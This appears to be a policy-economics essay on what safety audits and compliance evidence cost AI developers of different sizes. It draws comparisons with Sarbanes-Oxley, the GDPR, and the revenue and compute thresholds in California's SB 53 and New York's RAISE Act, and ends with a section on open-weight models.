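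For a company that wants to train a frontier model, the cost of training is a much larger obstacle than the cost of safety evidence. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated what developers would spend to comply with a strict draft of the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The table shows the total of its estimates for internal tests, outside evaluation, documentation and a quality system.

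| Computing operations used in training | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.3 per cent |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.4 per cent |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | €2 billion | €1.4 million | 0.07 per cent |

From the first row to the last, the investment grows 33-fold while the compliance cost less than doubles. The Future Society, which wanted stricter rules, allowed only €101,000 to €410,000 for outside evaluation. An AAL-2 audit at $1 million, plus the developer's own costs, would come to about $2 million to $3.5 million. That is 4 to 7 per cent of the cost of training a $50 million model and less than 0.2 per cent for a $2 billion one.

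Delay could hurt a newcomer more than the audit fee, as it can hurt a device maker with a single product. If an audit held up a start-up's only product for three months, and the start-up had 40 employees who each cost $350,000 a year, it would spend $3.5 million on staff during the delay.

### How evidence costs can protect established companies

A large company can spread a fixed cost over more sales. If evidence costs €200,000 a year, a company with 10,000 customers has to recover €20 from each, while one with 100 customers has to recover €2,000 from each, so the smaller company must charge more or earn less.

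Experience with regulators also helps established companies. A company that has been through several audits knows which records the auditors will ask for and employs people who keep them. A newcomer has to pay to learn this. Going first can be a disadvantage, though. The first companies to make new heart devices waited longer for approval than the companies that followed them.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman argued in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company may even support a costly rule if the rule raises its rivals' costs more than its own. Suppose a large company sells a million subscriptions a year, each of its small rivals sells 10,000, and a new rule costs every company $1 million a year. The rule adds $1 to the large company's cost per subscription and $100 to each rival's. If the rivals then raise their prices or close, allowing the large company to charge $5 more without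 losing customers, it gains $4 million a year after paying for compliance. Unlike a price war, this strategy does not require the large company to lose money first, and it can work even if the rivals survive.

Large companies can also raise rivals' costs by buying up something scarce. METR had at most 50 employees at the end of 2025, and six of its staff now work inside Anthropic. Nothing suggests that Anthropic wanted to keep evaluators away from competitors. But a newcomer may still wait longer or pay more for an auditor when the largest developers have already engaged the few qualified people.

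### What audits cost small listed companies

The clearest evidence on how audit costs affect small companies comes from accounting. After frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404(a) requires managers of listed companies to assess their own controls over financial reporting, such as who may approve a payment. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to check that assessment. The auditor's fee is an evidence cost, although the auditor's questions can lead a company to improve its controls.

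Companies had to comply starting in 2004 if their public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold, was at least $75 million. Smaller companies got repeated extensions, and Congress permanently exempted them from the outside audit in 2010. A company with a float of $76 million is much like one with $74 million, so researchers can estimate what the requirement costs by comparing companies just above and just below the threshold.

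Iliev (2010), in *The effect of SOX section 404*, used this comparison and found that compliance made reported earnings more conservative but reduced the market value of small companies. According to the abstract of a 2007 draft, reproduced in Sequence Inc.'s *Audit fees and Sarbanes-Oxley* (2007), average annual audit fees rose by $511,600, from $370,700 to $882,300. For a company with a float of $75 million, the increase is about 0.7 per cent of the float every year. The draft also corrected for companies that manipulated their float to avoid the rule.

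These were early costs, and regulators expected them to fall with practice. McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, looked at companies with floats between $25 million and $125 million from 2004 to 2015. Audit fees were 50 per cent higher and overheads 25 per cent higher at companies that had to comply. The gap narrowed in 2009 and 2010 but widened again from 2011, after regulators began to examine auditors' work on controls more closely. The overheads figure is a less reliable measure of compliance costs because it also includes expenses such as office rent and marketing.

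McCallen and colleagues found no sign that the outside audits made financial statements more reliable. Kinney and Shepardson (2011) found that small companies disclosed more weaknesses in their controls after their first outside audit, but that companies exempt from the audit showed a similar increase after their managers' first report. The audits more than doubled fees. A cheaper requirement may therefore produce much of the same information, at least when a company's own staff know where to look for problems.

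More recent figures are lower. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) examined 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2019 and 2023 and found that their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 per cent, in the year of the change. GAO warns that its sample does not represent all companies. One exempt biotechnology company expected a much larger increase, from $500,000 to $1 million, plus $400,000 in internal costs.

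GAO also cites a 2023 survey in which these costs grew much more slowly than revenue. Companies with revenue between $1 billion and $10 billion spent an average of $1 million to $1.3 million on internal compliance work, and those above $10 billion spent about $1.8 million. At those averages, a company with $1 billion in revenue would spend about 0.1 per cent of it on this work, while one with $20 billion would spend about 0.009 per cent.

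The accounting studies show that the burden is heavier for small companies, but not that large competitors gained customers as a result. Research on privacy law addresses that question more directly.

### Privacy law and market concentration

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, took effect on 25 May 2018. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied how it affected the vendors that supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor counts. They visited more than 27,000 popular websites repeatedly during 2018, each time appearing to be a user in France, and recorded which vendors' servers each site contacted.

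| Change since before the GDPR | One week after | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of all vendors | down 15 per cent | back to the earlier level |
| Concentration among all vendors | up 17 per cent | back to the earlier level |
| Use of advertising vendors | down 24 per cent | down 6 per cent |
| Concentration among advertising vendors | up 25 per cent | up 6 per cent |

Websites dropped small vendors more readily than large ones, and vendors owned by Google and Facebook accounted for much of the increase in concentration. The short-term result is convincing because three quarters of the fall in vendor use happened within two days of the deadline. The longer-term result is harder to interpret because vendor use had been growing for years, and Johnson and colleagues had no good group of unaffected websites for comparison. Websites may also have brought vendors back because regulators issued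 no fines in this industry until the end of 2020.

The GDPR mainly restricts what companies do with personal data, so this is not a direct measure of evidence costs, but the customers' behaviour is still relevant. Websites could be liable for data they shared with a vendor, and they may have chosen large vendors because those seemed safer or because their products were better. A bank that is liable for a harmful AI product might likewise choose a well-known supplier over a small one with equally good safeguards. Evidence that buyers trust would then help the small supplier, if it could afford to produce it.

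The effect on mobile apps is more disputed. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of available apps and cut new launches by 47 per cent. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much, so some of the missing apps would have attracted users.

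Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps at the same time. Nearly 117,000 apps disappeared in one day, more than a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which the law also covered, had no similar drop. It lost about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the deadline, but had been shrinking almost as fast before it. This gives strong reason to doubt that the GDPR caused a third of apps to leave.

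A survey of 650 German app developers by Janßen and colleagues provides evidence that doesn't depend on the number of apps in the store. One in seven developers had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey covered only developers still in business, so it may understate the effect. However, it doesn't separate the cost of protecting data from the cost of documenting that protection, or show whether the lost users moved to larger companies.

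### Which companies pay the most

Larger companies sometimes spend a greater share of their budget on compliance than small ones do. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi and Zhang estimated the share of each company's wage bill that pays for regulatory tasks. The share was highest at companies with around 500 employees, where it was about 47 per cent higher than at the smallest companies and 18 per cent higher than at the largest. These figures imply that the share is about 25 per cent higher at the largest companies than at the smallest.

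The Cato Institute, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, published the researchers' summary. The researchers combined descriptions of the tasks in each occupation with a survey of about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. The average company spent between 1.3 and 3.3 per cent of its wage bill on compliance, depending on how broadly they defined it. They say the share is highest at mid-sized companies because many rules exempt small companies, while large companies save money by giving the work to specialists. A company with 500 employees often gets neither benefit.

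The measure leaves out the initial cost of learning the rules and building relationships with regulators, which is probably hardest on new companies. It also covers all kinds of regulation, including tax in the broader definition, so it provides little information about the size of AI evidence costs. But it suggests that exemptions, which recent AI laws rely on heavily, shift the relative burden towards mid-sized companies.

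### Size thresholds in AI laws

The table shows how three laws treat smaller companies.

| Law | Whom it covers | Relief for smaller companies |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | No safety framework or risk summaries at revenue of $500 million or less |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers above the same computing threshold, if the model has a link to New York | Lighter duties below the same revenue line; universities doing academic research are exempt |
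| EU AI Act, high-risk products | Makers of products with listed uses, whatever the company's size | Simpler technical documentation and quality system |

Both state laws count the revenue of affiliated companies, so a large company cannot get under the revenue threshold by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. Under SB 53, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a developer below the threshold still has to publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Gathering these would take a few days at most. New York's law has a similar requirement and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York's law does not cover companies that only build on other developers' models, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier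 AI Developers* (2026) explains.

The state laws therefore remove most of the legal burden from small companies. The EU's high-risk rules only reduce it, because a biased hiring tool can harm applicants even if its maker is small. A small maker can use simpler forms but still has to test the tool and keep records. The Act also calls for lower assessment fees for small companies, but lower fees don't help companies that assess themselves.

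A company's costs jump when it crosses a threshold. By the earlier estimates, a large frontier developer's safety documents and internal audit cost at least $3.3 million a year, and an outside audit, including the developer's own costs, adds at least $2 million. The total of at least $5.3 million is about 1 per cent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.01 per cent for one with $50 billion. The burden therefore falls most heavily on companies just above the threshold, but it is unlikely to stop them from growing. A company with a 20 per cent profit margin would cover $5.3 million with about $27 million in additional sales.

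Companies could avoid the Sarbanes-Oxley threshold more easily than AI developers could avoid one based on revenue. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (2016) explains that a company just below the threshold had a reason to borrow instead of issuing shares, since new shares could push its float over $75 million. Other companies stayed small by investing less or paying out more cash. An AI developer would have to turn away paying customers to keep its revenue down, which is a much more expensive way to avoid an audit.

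### Small developers with dangerous models

A developer's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is. A start-up could raise $1 billion from investors, spend most of it on training and sell almost nothing. Because its revenue would be low, SB 53 would require it to publish the languages the model supports and its intended uses, but not an assessment of catastrophic risk.

New York's original law would have covered such a company. It applied to developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended version replaced the spending test with the $500 million revenue threshold. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 set its revenue threshold at $100 million to avoid overburdening start-ups, according to a July 2025 analysis by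 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

The computing threshold creates a different gap. Developers can train a smaller model on a large model's answers to give it similar abilities. This method, called distillation, may need far fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Jones Walker notes that New York's law as first signed covered distilled models. The amended law's definition, as given by Davis Wright Tremaine, refers only to the amount of computing used in training.

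California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that more legislation may then be needed. The state's technology department has to review the law's definitions every year, the National Law Review reports. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists which companies to cover among the decisions California must make to carry out the law. The EU already presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, whatever the developer's revenue.

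The evidence is mixed on how risky it is to exempt small listed companies from outside audits of their controls. GAO cites figures from the US securities regulator showing that an average of 2.5 per cent of small exempt companies had to correct a serious error in their accounts each year from 2014 to 2016, compared with 2.7 per cent of mid-sized companies that had these audits. The rate was 4 per cent for recently listed companies, which are exempt for up to five years, but young companies may make more mistakes with or without such an audit.

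Exempting small companies is easier to justify in accounting, because their investors can lose only what they put in. A small AI developer could cause damage far beyond its own value, so it is more like a small laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens. Low revenue would not be a good reason to exempt that laboratory from inspection.

A cheap screening test could find the few small developers that need closer attention. Suppose 50 developers fall below the revenue line and automated tests for dangerous abilities cost $50,000 per developer. Screening them all would cost $2.5 million, compared with $50 million to audit them all at $1 million each. If the tests flagged five developers for full audits, the total would be $7.5 million. A public agency could pay for the screening, so that a start-up would face a large bill only if its model showed signs of danger. However, a cheap test may miss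 abilities that only skilled elicitation would reveal.

### When evidence helps a newcomer

A credible audit may be worth more to a company customers have never heard of than to the largest developers, which they already know. If the company with $20 million in revenue keeps half of each additional dollar of sales after costs, a $1 million audit pays for itself by bringing in $2 million in new business, which might take only one large contract.

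Some evidence from financial markets supports this. GAO reviewed studies of newly listed companies that were allowed to disclose less and skip the outside audit of their controls. These companies tended to sell their shares at a larger discount when they went public, probably because investors knew less about them. But Iliev found that mandatory compliance lowered the value of small companies. Both results could be right if investors valued the audits at less than they cost. Voluntary audits avoid this problem because only companies that expect to benefit will buy them.

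Evidence from a model's maker can also reduce costs for downstream developers. If 1,000 companies rely on the same $1 million audit of a model, it costs $1,000 per company, and the frontier developer may have paid for it anyway. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes Every Eval Ever, a shared format for test results, with software that converts records from several common testing tools into it. A small company could use such records to see how a model performed on tasks like its own before paying for further tests.

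This helps small companies compete with each other and with larger makers of similar products, but it may also tie small companies to the biggest model suppliers. If only a few frontier developers can provide a thorough audit report, a cautious downstream developer will choose one of them, much as websites kept Google's and Facebook's services after the GDPR. The downstream developer still has to test its own product, because an audit of the model does not show whether a hiring tool built on it ranks applicants fairly.

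The lobbying record does not fit the simple claim that large developers seek regulation to harm their rivals. *California is trying to regulate its AI giants* reports that companies like OpenAI supported a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and industry pressure helped remove the audit requirement from New York's bill. This opposition doesn't show that evidence costs give large companies no advantage, because the state laws put most of their duties on large developers, which had good reason to resist costs that smaller rivals would escape. A large developer campaigning to lower the $500 million threshold would be clearer evidence of a strategy to raise rivals' costs.

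Voluntary commitments could favour established companies even without a law. The six companies in the White House accord have agreed to hire outside auditors. If government agencies and large businesses start to expect the same from every supplier, a small developer will need an audit to win their contracts even though the law exempts it. Buyers could limit this by asking for evidence that matches the product's risk instead of requiring what the largest developers provide.

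### Open-weight models

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. After release, thousands of people may modify it, and the original developer cannot stop or identify them. Evidence costs are therefore distributed differently than for a model that customers can use only through its developer's service.

A filter on the developer's own service does not protect downloaded copies of a model, so testing that filter provides no evidence about how others will use the model. A more useful test measures what the model can do after a skilled user has tried to train away its refusals. This requires more elicitation than testing the original version, but the developer can do it once, before release, and every later user can use the results.

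SB 53 treats the release of weights as a deployment, so a frontier developer has to publish its report at that point. The law leaves most later changes to the model unexamined. When a developer builds on an earlier model, further training counts towards the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and New York's law has a similar rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing, so a small company that downloads a frontier model and trains it a little further probably does not qualify, even if it removes the model's safeguards.

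Extending testing requirements to everyone who modifies a model would be expensive and hard to enforce. At $10,000 per test, testing 1,000 modified versions would cost $10 million, and people who wanted a dangerous version could keep it private. Most of the useful evidence has to come before release, when one company controls the weights and can still withhold them.

Open weights make outside testing cheaper in other ways, because researchers can examine the model without negotiating access or working on the developer's premises. The developer also cannot censor their findings. Researchers still need money for computing and staff, however, and a developer that gives its model away may have little revenue to fund them.

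Open-weight models make small downstream developers less dependent on the largest suppliers but can leave them with more evidence to produce. The maker of a hiring tool built on such a model may have no supplier under contract to answer an authority's questions about it. But it can keep using exactly the version it tested. A supplier that runs a model on its own servers may replace it within months, and the toolmaker would then have to pay to repeat at least some of its tests.
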